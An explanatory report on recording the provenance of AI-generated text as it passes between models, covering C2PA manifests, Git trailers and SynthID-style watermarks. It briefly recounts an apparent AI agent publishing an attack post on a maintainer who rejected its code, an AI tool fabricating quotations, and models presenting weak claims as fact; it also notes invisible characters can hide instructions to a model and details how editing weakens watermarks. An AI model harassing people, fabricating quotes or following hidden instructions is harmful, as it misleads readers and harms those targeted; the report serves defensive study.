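# Keeping track of machine authorship when AI outputs feed other AI systems

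## What a record of machine authorship has to say

Provenance is the record of where a piece of content came from, what produced it and what happened to it afterwards. The general standard for such records in computing is *PROV-DM* (2013), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. *PROV-DM* describes the history of anything, whether a file, a car or an idea, in terms of entities (the things themselves), activities (what people or programs did with them) and agents (whoever or whatever is responsible).

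Language models make such records harder to keep. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the next reader of that text is often another model. An AI agent is a model that software allows to search, call tools and send messages. It reads web pages, tool results and other agents' messages, any of which may be machine-written. A hop is one step in which content passes from one model to another, which reads it and writes something new. Label loss occurs when the provenance record disappears or becomes wrong along the way because a person or program copied, converted, rewrote or merged the content.

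### Three questions of authorship

For machine text, the question "Who wrote this?" has three parts: who chose the words (wording authorship), who supplied the claims (content authorship), and which system acted and on whose instruction (action authorship).

In a case from February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the plotting library Matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an account called "MJ Rathbun", apparently an AI agent. A blog post attacking Shambaugh followed. The technology site Ars Technica covered the affair and then retracted its article. In an editor's note, which PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reproduces, the site admitted to "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool". The article cited Shambaugh's own blog, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated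 Article*, but the quotations were not in it. Three different parties were therefore involved, with Shambaugh as the cited source, an AI tool producing the quoted words, and the newsroom deciding to publish. Quotation marks are a small provenance record of who chose the words, and here the record was false. Shambaugh pointed this out in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and added that Ars Technica had never contacted him.

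The authorship of the attack post is less clear. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the anonymous operator rotated between several AI models, so the account name does not show which model chose the words. The operator also says he neither commissioned the post nor read it before it went up, but that is one anonymous person's word. 404 Media saw no way to tell an autonomous agent from a human pretending to be one, based on what was public at the time. Of the three questions, the one about action is the hardest to answer from the text alone.

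Before AI systems wrote text, the sociologist Erving Goffman divided the speaker into three roles: the animator, who utters the words; the author, who composes them; and the principal, whose position they express and who is accountable for them. A politician delivering a speechwriter's text is its animator and principal but not its author. *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship* (O'Driscoll and McGreal, 2026) applies these roles to academic writing done with AI help. They suit cases where a person vouches for the claims. In a chain of models, though, the source of a claim and the party who gave the instructions are often unrelated, and Goffman's category of principal doesn't distinguish between them.

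The W3C web standard fits better because it has separate relations for attribution (this text belongs to that agent), derivation (this text came from that one) and delegation (this agent acted on behalf of that one). These line up roughly with wording, content and action. Its example of delegation is a student who puts up a web page for a university department. The department's instruction may matter a good deal even if the student's identity does not.

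Most labels in use are much cruder. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, calls the usual declaration that AI was involved in preparing a manuscript "often true but weak". A passage can be written by a human and edited by AI, generated by AI and then fully reviewed, or based on a model's ideas without containing any of its sentences. A yes-or-no label either marks all of these the same way or gets some of them wrong.

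### A chain of models

Suppose a model wrote on a web page that a cement works closed in 2019, and nobody checked the page. Someone then uses three models to produce a report on the regional building trade. Model A summarises the page. Model B reads the summary and concludes that cement has been scarce in the region since 2019. Model C writes up B's conclusions as a report. The person publishes the report under their own name, and months later a crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, collects it as training data for a new model.

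| Text | Who chose the words | Who supplied the claims | Who acted, and for whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | An unnamed model | Unknown | The site's owner |
| Summary | Model A | The web page | A, for the person |
| Conclusions | Model B | The page (closure), B (scarcity) | B, for the person |
| Report | Model C | The page and B | C, for the person |
| Published report | Model C, under a person's name | The page and B | The person |
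| Training copy | Model C | The page and B | The crawler's operator |

The wording column changes each time one model passes its output to another, while the content column keeps its earlier entries and adds new ones. By the time the report exists, the model that wrote the original page no longer appears in the wording column, even though the one fact everything else depends on came from that model. A flawless record of wording would therefore list Model C but not the unchecked page.

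Deployed AI systems have already been observed using other AI systems' output as a source. Ammon News' *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal* reports that in tests by the Guardian in January 2026, GPT-5.2, then the latest ChatGPT model, cited the AI-generated encyclopedia Grokipedia nine times in response to more than a dozen questions. Those citations let readers see the source, but heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* adds that some answers apparently drew on Grokipedia without listing it.

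### Where a record can live

Attached metadata travels with a file or message but outside the text. Examples include the author field of a PDF and the signed block of data that the industry standard C2PA binds to a file. A watermark is a statistical pattern in the model's word choices that can be detected with a secret key. A run record is a log or graph, kept separately from the text and its file, of what each agent read, called and wrote.

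*Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey by the US standards agency NIST, points out that anyone who copies a file can alter or remove its metadata, and that social media platforms often strip it, sometimes to protect privacy. Metadata also generally can't follow raw text, such as a chat reply or a pasted paragraph, from one application to another, because the text has no file to carry it.

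Records kept outside the text avoid this, but whoever holds the text has to find the right record. They could look it up using a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the content. Changing a single comma completely changes an ordinary cryptographic hash, so the lookup fails once anyone edits the text. A watermark with room for an identifier could also point to the record. Alternatively, a model provider could store everything its model generates and compare new text against it, though NIST noted in 2024 that researchers had not yet studied this idea extensively.

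None of these guarantees that a record is true. A digital signature shows that a particular signer vouched for the metadata and that nobody has changed it since, but the signer may still be mistaken.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) describes software that wraps each call to a model and stores the prompt, the response and the model's name and settings. It links these to the agent and the tool that made the call, forming a graph that an investigator can use to trace any output back to its origins. But the graph stays on the server, and *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) observes that once somebody pastes the text into an email, nothing in the text leads back to the log. It proposes that each agent put its own keyed signal in its wording, so that an auditor who holds the keys can later identify which agent wrote each part. This method assumes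 that every agent cooperates. It also traces only the wording, so in the cement report it would identify Model C but nothing before it.

To make a record of authorship, a person or a piece of software notes the text's origin when it is created, whereas a style detector estimates from the finished text how likely it is that a machine produced it. (NIST uses "synthetic content detection" for both reading a recorded mark and inferring origin from other characteristics.) Even a perfect style detector would only identify whether a person or a machine produced the wording. If a person restates the cement claim in their own words, the detector should correctly report human writing.

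### Why the break comes at the model

A model reads only tokens. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the context window as all the text a model can reference while generating a response, including the response itself. Apart from what the model's parameters retain from training, nothing outside that window can influence the output. A file's metadata is outside the window unless software puts it there.

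Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, explains that its model Claude processes an image as visual tokens, each covering a patch of 28 by 28 pixels. Claude receives no metadata with the image, so a record of authorship stored there would not reach it. The guide also warns developers not to rely on Claude to recognise synthetic images. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* states that its model does not process file names or metadata either.

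*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, notes that OpenAI labels images from its generator DALL·E 3 with C2PA metadata. If a user uploads one of these images to ChatGPT, the model receives the pixels without the label, even if the label is still intact on the file.

Text works the same way. The program that fetches the web page for Model A determines which parts of the page become tokens, so a machine-readable statement of origin in the page's header reaches A only if a programmer arranged for it.

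That half of the problem is easy to fix, at least in principle, because software can check the label and write a line about it into the context window. The other half is harder because A's summary is a new entity, not an edited copy of the page. W3C calls the production of a new entity a generation. An image editor can copy the old file's metadata to the new one, but a model outputs tokens with no metadata attached. The summary therefore has no record of its origin unless the model writes one into the text or the surrounding software creates one.

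A fresh record that lists everything in the context window overstates what the output drew on. W3C warns that using something does not amount to deriving from it, and gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour that never reaches the canvas. Model A may have had ten pages in its context and drawn on only one. A log of all ten would be accurate about what A read but would do little to show where the cement claim came from.

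Hops also occur within a single agent. Each response becomes part of a later input, and when a conversation grows too long, Anthropic recommends compaction, in which a summary replaces the earlier parts. The conversation may show early in a task that a figure came from an unchecked page, but by the end the agent may have only its own summary to go by.

### Who needs the record

Model B and anyone checking its work are the first to need the record, because they have to decide how far to rely on A's summary. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested how unreliable such summaries can be. Twelve models were given sets of five pages about invented subjects, with every page in a set tracing back to one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. Seven models presented the claim as established fact in 29% to 96% of the 100 cases. The other five, including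 GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did so in 5% or fewer, so not all models fail this way when they have the pages.

The older GPT-4o judged the claims well, but its written summaries often failed to convey those judgements to the next step. Asked directly, it marked 97 of the 100 cases correctly. When the next step received only GPT-4o's summary, 76 of 100 answers called the claim established. Attaching GPT-4o's own label to the summary cut that to 3.

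A fuller record does not necessarily help B more. When Jiao and colleagues gave the worst-performing model the complete graph of which page cited which, it still presented 22 of 30 weak claims as fact. It presented none as fact when given a plain verdict on the provenance. B needs a short conclusion it can act on, and someone upstream competent to reach it. B also benefits from knowing which statements A inherited and which A added. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) finds that this distinction is harder to draw once claims are passed on without their source or support status. The framework it proposes keeps the source and support status attached to each claim, but does not check whether the claim is true.

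An auditor usually reads the record after something has gone wrong, and wants the detail that B can do without. Souza and colleagues list the questions: which input led an agent to its decision, how the decision changed the rest of the work, which outputs it affected, and where the bad data entered. Their test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent is meant to choose the settings for each layer. Each choice feeds the next, so one early error can affect the whole part. Action authorship matters most to an auditor, and only a run record is likely to contain it. Even a complete run record is limited because, as *AI Identity* points out, provenance can establish where an agent came from and how its makers built it, but not why it acted as it did.

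A developer choosing training data has the least information. The cement report is one page among a vast number, and the developer has no access to anyone's logs, so they need a mark that a program can read with little computation. They need to know whether a machine produced the text and whether anyone checked it, but the chain of instructions hardly matters to them. Machine production matters because models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose accuracy and diversity (model collapse). *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that web pages declare the origin of their content, the chain of sources behind it and the level of human oversight. The cement report was published with a person's name at the top and none of these declarations.

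## Signed metadata and labels attached to files and code

The person who published the cement report could have attached a record of its origin to the PDF. The main open standard for this is C2PA, named after the industry body behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The coalition calls the signed block of metadata a manifest or, in everyday language, a Content Credential. It says that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of the standard by early 2026. The standard's usual example is a photograph, and some of its rules work poorly for text.

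### How software builds and checks a manifest

The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), divides a manifest into three parts. Assertions are statements about the file, such as which program made it. The claim is a list of those assertions, and the claim signature is a digital signature on the list. If the software running Model C saves the report as a signed PDF, it goes through these steps:

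1. It writes the assertions. One of them lists the actions behind the file and has to begin with either "created", for a new file, or "opened", for an existing file that somebody is editing. For a file made by AI, the "created" entry gives the time, the name of the software and a standard term for the kind of source.
2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the PDF and stores it as another assertion, called the hard binding. The hash leaves out the bytes set aside for the manifest, because a manifest can't contain a fingerprint of itself.
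3. It writes the claim, which points to each assertion and includes that assertion's hash.
4. It signs the claim with the signer's private key.
5. It embeds the result in the PDF, or stores it in a separate file or online.

The signature covers the claim, the claim holds hashes of the assertions, and one of the assertions holds a hash of the PDF. If someone changes a word of the report, the PDF no longer matches its stored hash. If they then replace that hash, the assertion no longer matches the claim, and they can't sign a new claim without the key.

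A checking program, which C2PA calls a validator, follows the same links. It verifies the signature and confirms that the signer's certificate was valid at the time of signing. It then compares each assertion with its hash and recomputes the PDF's hash. With a trusted time stamp, this check still works years later. The time in the list of actions is weaker evidence because the software records it itself.

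C2PA maintains a list of trusted certificate issuers, and those issuers certify hardware and software. The signature on the report would therefore normally identify the application that made the PDF, not the person named on the title page. Version 2.2 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* notes that action entries once had an "actors" field, which C2PA removed in version 2.0. An extension from the Creator Assertions Working Group, covered in World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, now handles personal identity outside the core standard. Without the extension, a manifest can show which program acted but has no standard place to record whom it acted for.

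### What a valid manifest proves

A valid manifest proves that a particular key holder signed these statements about this exact file, but not that the statements are true. Model A's summary could have a valid manifest even if its claim that the cement works closed is false. C2PA's guiding principles exclude judgements about whether provenance data is good or bad.

The signer does not necessarily vouch for every statement. The specification separates assertions the signer created from assertions the software gathered from elsewhere, and it does not attribute the gathered ones to the signer. A program that lists both together under the signer's name would mislead its readers.

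A manifest can also be incomplete. The software can set a flag declaring that it has listed every action. If the flag is missing, C2PA says readers may assume that unlisted actions took place. A standard action called "unknown" covers cases where something happened to the file and the software can't tell what. People can redact assertions from earlier manifests, but they have to declare that they did so. C2PA also encourages developers to let creators choose what to include, mainly for privacy. The specification sets out how to generate and verify credentials, but not how companies build this into their products (C2PA, 2025).

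A manifest from an AI company needs particular care as evidence of authorship. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that Claude may not be the original author of a file that carries its mark, because people also use Claude to proofread, translate or convert files. The mark is evidence that Claude processed the file, so an essay that someone wrote themselves and asked Claude to convert to another format could carry the same mark as one Claude wrote from scratch.

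### Terms for machine-made and mixed content

To state what kind of source a file came from, C2PA borrows a vocabulary from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) lists the terms that matter for AI:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | A trained model made the whole file, without existing media as a primary input |
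| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | A generative model added to, corrected or enhanced the file |
| compositeSynthetic | The file mixes several elements, at least one of them from generative AI |
| humanEdits | A person made the content or the change |

These terms work reasonably well for pictures. They cover copying and mixing but not restating, so Model A's summary is harder to classify. A model chose every word, which suggests the first term, but the primary input was an existing web page, which the definition excludes. The composite terms don't fit either. IPTC's *Composite with trained algorithmic media* (2023) defines that term as combining a model's output with other media, and the summary contains no passage from the original page.

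Even C2PA's own examples vary in how they label AI changes to files. One labels an AI enhancement of an existing file as `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`, while another labels an AI edit as `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia`. A developer who filters training data by these terms could reasonably treat them all as "some AI involved", but shouldn't rely much on the differences between them.

C2PA offers two ways to be more precise. An optional AI disclosure assertion can name the model and state the level of human oversight, for example "prompt_guided". Software can also mark the part of a file that an action changed. In a PDF with structural tags, it can record that an AI tool wrote paragraphs 3 to 5 of the first section. In a PDF without tags, it can only give a page number and a rectangle on the page. Either way, the editing program must have tracked what the model wrote, and C2PA lets programs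 omit the location when they haven't.

### Ingredients and the cement report

In C2PA, an ingredient is an earlier file, or other data, that went into a new file. C2PA defines three relations between the two. With `parentOf`, the new file is an edited version of the ingredient. With `componentOf`, the ingredient is one piece of the new file, such as a photo on a page. With `inputTo`, the ingredient went into a computational process, such as a generative model, that produced or changed the new file.

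For chains of models, the important relation is `inputTo`, which can cover reference files, settings and the prompt. C2PA describes such inputs as "contextual provenance rather than compositional derivation". The model may have had the material without using it, as with the painter's unused colour in W3C's example.

When software adds an ingredient that has its own manifests, it first validates them and then normally copies them into the new file, so the newest file in a chain can contain the whole recorded history. If the ingredient has no manifest, a validator notes that its provenance is unknown and continues. A failed check doesn't stop the process either. The software records the failure, and under C2PA, that record counts as an acknowledgement that someone saw the problem and went ahead.

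Suppose that every tool in the cement example saved its output as a file and supported the standard fully. The person then opened the report in an editor and added their name. The chain would look like this:

| File | First action | Source type | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Created by Model A's software | trainedAlgorithmicMedia, as the nearest fit | `inputTo`: the web page, with no manifest; the prompt |
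| Conclusions | Created by Model B's software | trainedAlgorithmicMedia | `inputTo`: the summary and its manifest; the prompt |
| Report | Created by Model C's software | trainedAlgorithmicMedia | `inputTo`: the conclusions and the manifests of A and B; the prompt |
| Published report | Opened in the person's editor, then edited | humanEdits, for the edit | `parentOf`: the report and all three earlier manifests |

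An auditor who had only the published PDF could follow four manifests back to the web page, whereas a record of wording alone would stop at Model C. But the origin of the page itself would still be unknown. Under C2PA, software is supposed to state a source type for reference images that have no manifest, and it could do the same for a web page. However, Model A's software has no way to detect that a model wrote this page, so any source type it stated would be a signed guess.

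A program that read only the newest manifest in the chain would find a human edit and might classify the document as human work. It would have to follow the `parentOf` link to identify Model C as the writer. The validator can compare only the newest manifest with an actual file, because the summary and the conclusions are no longer available to hash. For the older manifests, it can check the signatures and read the validation results that later software stored.

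C2PA also lets software mark which region of an ingredient is relevant, so a manifest could in principle point to the one line about the closure. The software would first need data showing that Model A relied on that line.

Recording prompts would help with action authorship, because they contain the instructions each model received. They may also contain personal or confidential information, and C2PA advises software makers to get their writers' consent. Unless someone redacts it, a prompt embedded in one file carries over into every later file that uses that file as an ingredient. Companies therefore have a good reason to leave prompts out, but the files then lack a record of the instructions.

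A manifest can influence Model B only if software turns it into text that B can read. C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification* defines a plain-text view of a manifest and its validation results. C2PA states that nobody can verify this view independently of the original, so Model B would have to rely on the software that supplied it.

### What happens in Microsoft 365

Signed metadata is harder to maintain in office documents than in finished photographs because many people handle the documents. In documentation from December 2026, Microsoft (2026) describes three layers of marking for text that its assistant Copilot produces. The first is a C2PA manifest, which Word, Excel and PowerPoint files created by Copilot can carry. The second is Office's own provenance marker, stored inside files that people create or edit with AI-enabled features. The third is a watermark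 in the wording.

The signed manifest applies to a file that Copilot created and no user has altered. Microsoft says the C2PA standard doesn't yet support Office editing and co-authoring, so the manifest may be lost when someone co-authors the file or edits it, even to correct a typo.

The Office marker survives editing and co-authoring within Microsoft 365. It is an identifier stored in a separate part of the document, and it contains far less information than a manifest. According to Microsoft, the marker means that someone created or edited the file, or something in it, with the help of AI. It doesn't mean that AI generated all the content, or necessarily any specific part of it. A report that Copilot wrote in full and a report in which Copilot polished one sentence would both have the marker. Microsoft also states that its provenance information doesn't record who wrote each part of a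 file or who is responsible for publishing it.

The detailed record of authorship is fragile, and the more durable marker carries almost none of that information. An employer could use the marker to find documents that may need review, but it would be a poor basis for accusing an employee of having a machine write their report.

Outside Microsoft's own applications, even the marker can be lost if the file is converted to another format or saved in an application that doesn't preserve the metadata. Anthropic lists similar risks for the manifests on Claude's files, including format conversion, re-saving and screenshots. Social media platforms also strip metadata, so a missing manifest is not evidence of human authorship. Neither Microsoft nor Anthropic reports how often its files lose these records.

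C2PA has a partial remedy for when a platform strips the embedded manifest from a file. The signer can keep a copy of the manifest in an online repository and link it to the content through a soft binding, which is either an invisible watermark or a fingerprint that tolerates small changes. Software can then use the soft binding to find the copy. But the platform has usually changed the file as well, for instance by compressing it, so the original hash no longer matches, and C2PA expects validation to report failures in such cases. The user recovers a likely history of the content, but no proof that the signer approved this version.

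### Text without a file

When someone copies a paragraph from a report into a chat window, the manifest stays with the file. In its implementation guidance, C2PA gives text as an example of a format that doesn't support embedding and suggests storing the manifest separately.

Version 2.4 of the specification nevertheless includes three ways to embed a manifest in text, according to the *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. One is for HTML pages, and the site that published the cement page could have used it to sign the page. Another is for structured text such as source code. Chat replies and other free-form text need the third, which hides the manifest among the characters.

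This method stores a manifest in text using variation selectors, which are invisible characters in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character computers use. A variation selector normally follows a visible character and selects one of its forms, such as the coloured or plain version of a symbol. There are 256 variation selectors, one for each possible value of a byte, so software can turn each byte of the manifest into one invisible character and add the whole string to the text. A 5,000-byte manifest would add 5,000 invisible characters to a reply that might have 500 visible ones.

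To check the text, a validator removes the hidden string, converts the remaining characters to a standard form and computes their hash, which has to match the one in the manifest. This works if someone copies the complete reply and pastes it unchanged. If they copy two sentences out of ten, the validator has to reject the manifest, although C2PA suggests that it tell the user, where possible, that the text looks like a fragment. Correcting a comma also breaks the match. So does pasting two signed replies into one document, because neither reply's hash covers the combined text.

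The Unicode community has objected to the method itself. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, find that C2PA uses valid characters in a way that violates Unicode's rules for them, though they accept that the design is unlikely to interfere with searching or text display. A proposal two months later poses a more serious threat to the scheme. Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026), in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, proposed that version 18.0 of Unicode allow only one variation selector after a suitable character. Software should show any extra selector as a missing character, typically an empty box, so a signed reply would end in thousands of boxes.

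Invisible characters are a security risk because an attacker can use them to give a model instructions that a person reading the text can't see. A company that removes them before passing text to its models would be taking a sensible precaution, but it would also delete every manifest embedded in the text.

According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a third-party library that embeds C2PA manifests in text as hidden characters, the specification recommends this method only where no other way of embedding is feasible. It could be useful for a press statement that people should copy whole or not at all. It can't help when text passes from Model A to Model B, because B writes new text. Even if B reproduced the hidden characters perfectly, the manifest would fail the check because its hash wouldn't match the new text.

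### Code

Most programming languages let source files contain comments that the computer ignores. The structured-text method puts a manifest in such a comment. *c2pa-structured-text*, another third-party library, writes the manifest between two marker lines, using the language's comment symbol. The hash covers the exact bytes of the rest of the file, so it will no longer match if a tool changes even the indentation. This method may suit a finished script that a company releases to customers, but programmers who change a file several times a day would have to sign it again after every change.

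Most software projects already record authorship in Git, their version-control system. Git stores a project's history as a series of commits. Each commit contains a snapshot of the files, the name of an author, a message and a link to the commit before it. Programmers can add structured lines, called trailers, at the end of the message. A common one is "Co-authored-by", followed by a name and an email address. Coding agents such as Claude Code can add a trailer naming themselves.

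A trailer is easy to add and read, but it applies to the whole commit. It looks the same whether an assistant wrote 5 lines and a programmer wrote 200, or the reverse. Git doesn't check trailers, so anyone can add a false one or delete a true one. Signing the commit protects the trailer against later changes but, as with C2PA, doesn't ensure that it is true. An accurate trailer on the "MJ Rathbun" contribution could have named the model that wrote the code.

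Line-level formats are meant to fix the problem of scale. Agent Trace, an open format from the maker of the code editor Cursor, records ranges of lines in a file and whether a person, an AI or a mixture of the two produced them. It can also link a range to the conversation in which the AI wrote it. This comes close to a full record of wording, and the conversation may show who asked for the code. But when somebody inserts a function at the top of a file, every range below it shifts, and software has to update the record or match the lines again by their content.

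When programmers merge a branch (a separate line of development), the method they use affects which authorship records survive. Suppose the branch has three commits. Claude Code wrote the first and added a trailer, a programmer wrote the second, and a different assistant wrote the third and added its own trailer. An ordinary merge keeps all three commits and their messages in the project's history. A squash merge replaces them with one new commit and one new message. If the new message keeps both trailers, the programmer's lines appear in a commit that credits two AI systems. If the programmer shortens the message to a single sentence, it no longer mentions either system.

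Squashing also affects Git's "blame" command, which shows the last commit to change each line. Before the squash, the command could separate the programmer's lines from the assistants', but afterwards it gives the same commit for all of them. The original commits may remain on the hosting service's page for the proposed change, though somebody has to know to look there.

Records stored outside the commit message can also be separated from the code they describe. Git can attach notes to a commit, and these suit line-level data. But Git finds notes by the commit's hash, and both squashing commits and rebasing them (replaying them on top of newer work) produce new hashes. The notes stay with the old commits unless the team has set up its tools to carry them over. Git also doesn't send notes to other people's copies of the project by default. A crawler that collects only the current version of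 each file for training data gets no notes, trailers or commits.

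## Watermarks in the wording

A crawler that discards metadata and commit history still collects the words. A watermark is a pattern in those words, so it survives copying into an email, a chat window or a training set. The provider's software creates the pattern only by changing how the model makes random choices between words. But the mark contains far less information than a manifest. It can show that a particular company's model probably chose the wording, but it includes no sources, instructions or dates.

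### How SynthID-Text works

Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe SynthID-Text, the method Google uses in its Gemini chatbot. To write a token, a language model first gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. SynthID-Text replaces this single draw with a tournament:

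1. The software computes a hash of the last four tokens and a secret key. The result, called the seed, looks random, but anyone with the key can compute it again from the text.
2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1, with a new set of scores for each round of the tournament.
3. The software draws a number of candidates using the model's probabilities. A likely token can appear several times.
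4. The candidates compete in pairs. The one with the higher score for that round goes through, and a random choice settles ties. The final winner becomes the next token.

Suppose Model B has written "Since 2019, cement in the region has been" and the software runs a two-round tournament with four candidates for the next word: "scarce", "limited", "scarce" and "rare". In the first round, "limited" scores 1 and the other words score 0. "Limited" beats the first "scarce", while the second "scarce" ties with "rare" and wins the random tiebreak. In the second round, "scarce" scores 1 and "limited" scores 0, so B writes "scarce". If the preceding words had been different, the scores would have been too, and "limited" might have won.

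Winning tokens tend to have high scores. To test a finished text, a detector with the key recomputes the seeds and averages the scores:

Score = (1 / mT) × Σ gᵢ(xₜ, rₜ), summed over all T tokens and all m rounds

Here xₜ is the token at position t, rₜ is its seed, and gᵢ is the score in round i. The scores in unmarked text behave like coin tosses, so their average is close to 0.5, while the average in marked text is higher. Testing takes little compute because the detector doesn't need to run the language model.

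Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 rounds. A literal tournament of that size would need more than a billion candidates for each token, but software can get the same result by adjusting the probabilities round by round. With 30 rounds, a small Google model took 0.57% longer to generate each token.

Readers shouldn't notice the watermark. With two candidates in each match, each token's chance of winning, averaged over all possible seeds, is the same as in an ordinary draw. Google compared about 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini responses, and the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.02% or less.

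### Why facts and short texts carry little signal

The tournament affects the output only when the model has real alternatives. If every candidate is the same token, that token wins whatever its scores are. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work, "Principia…", where the only correct next word is "Mathematica".

A short calculation for the first round shows how much this matters. Let c be the probability that two draws produce the same token. If they do, the winner's expected score is ½. If they produce different tokens, the winner scores 0 only when both tokens score 0, which happens a quarter of the time, so its expected score is ¾. Overall:

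Expected score = ½ + (1 − c) / 4

With two equally likely words, c is ½ and the expected score is 0.625. If one word has a probability of 99%, c is about 0.98 and the expected score is about 0.505. The expected score for unmarked text is 0.5, so the first case contributes about 25 times as much signal as the second.

The model usually has little choice of wording when it writes names, dates, sums, quotations or code. In code, Anthropic expects to find the mark mainly in places such as comments, which can vary without breaking the program. In the cement report, "2019" and the name of the works would carry almost no signal. Most of the signal would be in the surrounding phrasing, although an auditor is likely to care more about the facts.

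Watermarks are hard to detect in short texts because they contain few choices, and chance can easily push the average of a few scores above 0.5. A paragraph from a newer model may also carry less signal than one of the same length from an older model. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, and that training on human feedback can reduce variety.

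Proofreading leaves a weak mark for the same reason. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warns that press offices could put an AI signature on a human-written press release by having Claude clean it up or translate it. A translation does carry the text watermark, because Claude chooses every word. But when Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, it copies nearly all the words, and Anthropic says the few corrections may not be enough for detection.

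### How much text an edited document needs

A detector also has to work out how likely it is that an average above 0.5 arose by chance. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, a paper from Meta on a competing watermark, use a standard statistical test for SynthID-Text:

Z = (S − Nμ₀) / (σ₀√N)

S is the sum of the token scores and N is the number of tokens. μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of one token's score in unmarked text. Z is the number of standard deviations by which the text's score exceeds the score expected without a watermark. A threshold of about 2.3 would wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts.

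Suppose a marked token scores δ more than an unmarked one on average. For a fully marked text, the expected value of Z is δ√N / σ₀. Now suppose that someone edits the text or mixes it with other writing, so that only a fraction f of the tokens keeps its signal and the others score like unmarked text. The expected excess in S falls from Nδ to fNδ, while the denominator stays the same:

Z = f × δ√N / σ₀

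When only a fraction f of the tokens keep their signal, the test statistic Z is multiplied by f. Z grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so the detector needs 1/f² times as much text to bring it back to its old value. If a quarter of the tokens keep their signal, it needs 16 times as much. The Z of a 200-token reply would drop from 4 to 1, and it would take 3,200 tokens of equally mixed text to reach 4 again.

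This calculation assumes that the token scores are independent. Repeated phrases violate this assumption, because the same token after the same preceding tokens always gets the same score. A slogan that appears ten times provides no more evidence than one that appears once. Sander and colleagues therefore count each combination of preceding tokens and next token only once. The calculation also assumes that the extra text offers the model as much choice as the original did.

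Editing damages more tokens than the editor changes. With SynthID-Text's four-token seed, a token keeps its signal only if it and the four tokens before it are all intact. If an editor replaces a random fraction q of the tokens, then f is roughly (1 − q)⁵:

| Tokens replaced | Tokens that keep their signal | Text needed for equal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 1.7 times as much |
| 10% | 59% | 2.9 times as much |
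| 25% | 24% | 18 times as much |
| 50% | 3% | about 1,000 times as much |

Real edits usually damage the watermark less than this because they cluster. Someone who rewrites one paragraph in four leaves the other three almost untouched. The figures fit Anthropic's statement that light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely but replacing every word will.

The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on the use. Dathathri and colleagues report detection rates at a threshold that flags 1% of unmarked texts. A developer who applied that threshold to a billion human-written pages would wrongly exclude 10 million of them from the training data. A stricter threshold would lower that number, but the detector would then need longer texts.

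Sander and colleagues also object to the trained detector that Dathathri and colleagues used in most of their experiments. It estimates the probability that a text carries the mark, but it can't guarantee a particular rate of false alarms, and Sander and colleagues found that it was much less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. They have an interest in the comparison, but their objection is sound where a positive result could lead to an accusation. Dathathri and colleagues also offer scoring methods that produce an ordinary statistical significance level.

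### Which providers mark their text

Text watermarking spread quickly in the second half of 2026, after the EU's requirement to mark AI-generated content took effect in August. Anthropic announced its watermark that month. The watermark uses a version of SynthID-Text, and Anthropic traces the general idea to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region.

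By early December, Anthropic had listed text watermarks for 19 models, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. For six of the older ones, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words. Text that Claude wrote before its model supported watermarking has no mark.

Few people can check for the mark. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for eligible organisations such as regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and educational institutions, and for some companies that have to verify their own Claude outputs. In contrast, anyone can use a free tool to check the signed manifest on a file from Claude. Restricting the detector makes it harder for someone to keep editing a text until the mark disappears. But it also prevents ordinary developers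 from having Model B's software test incoming text for Claude's mark.

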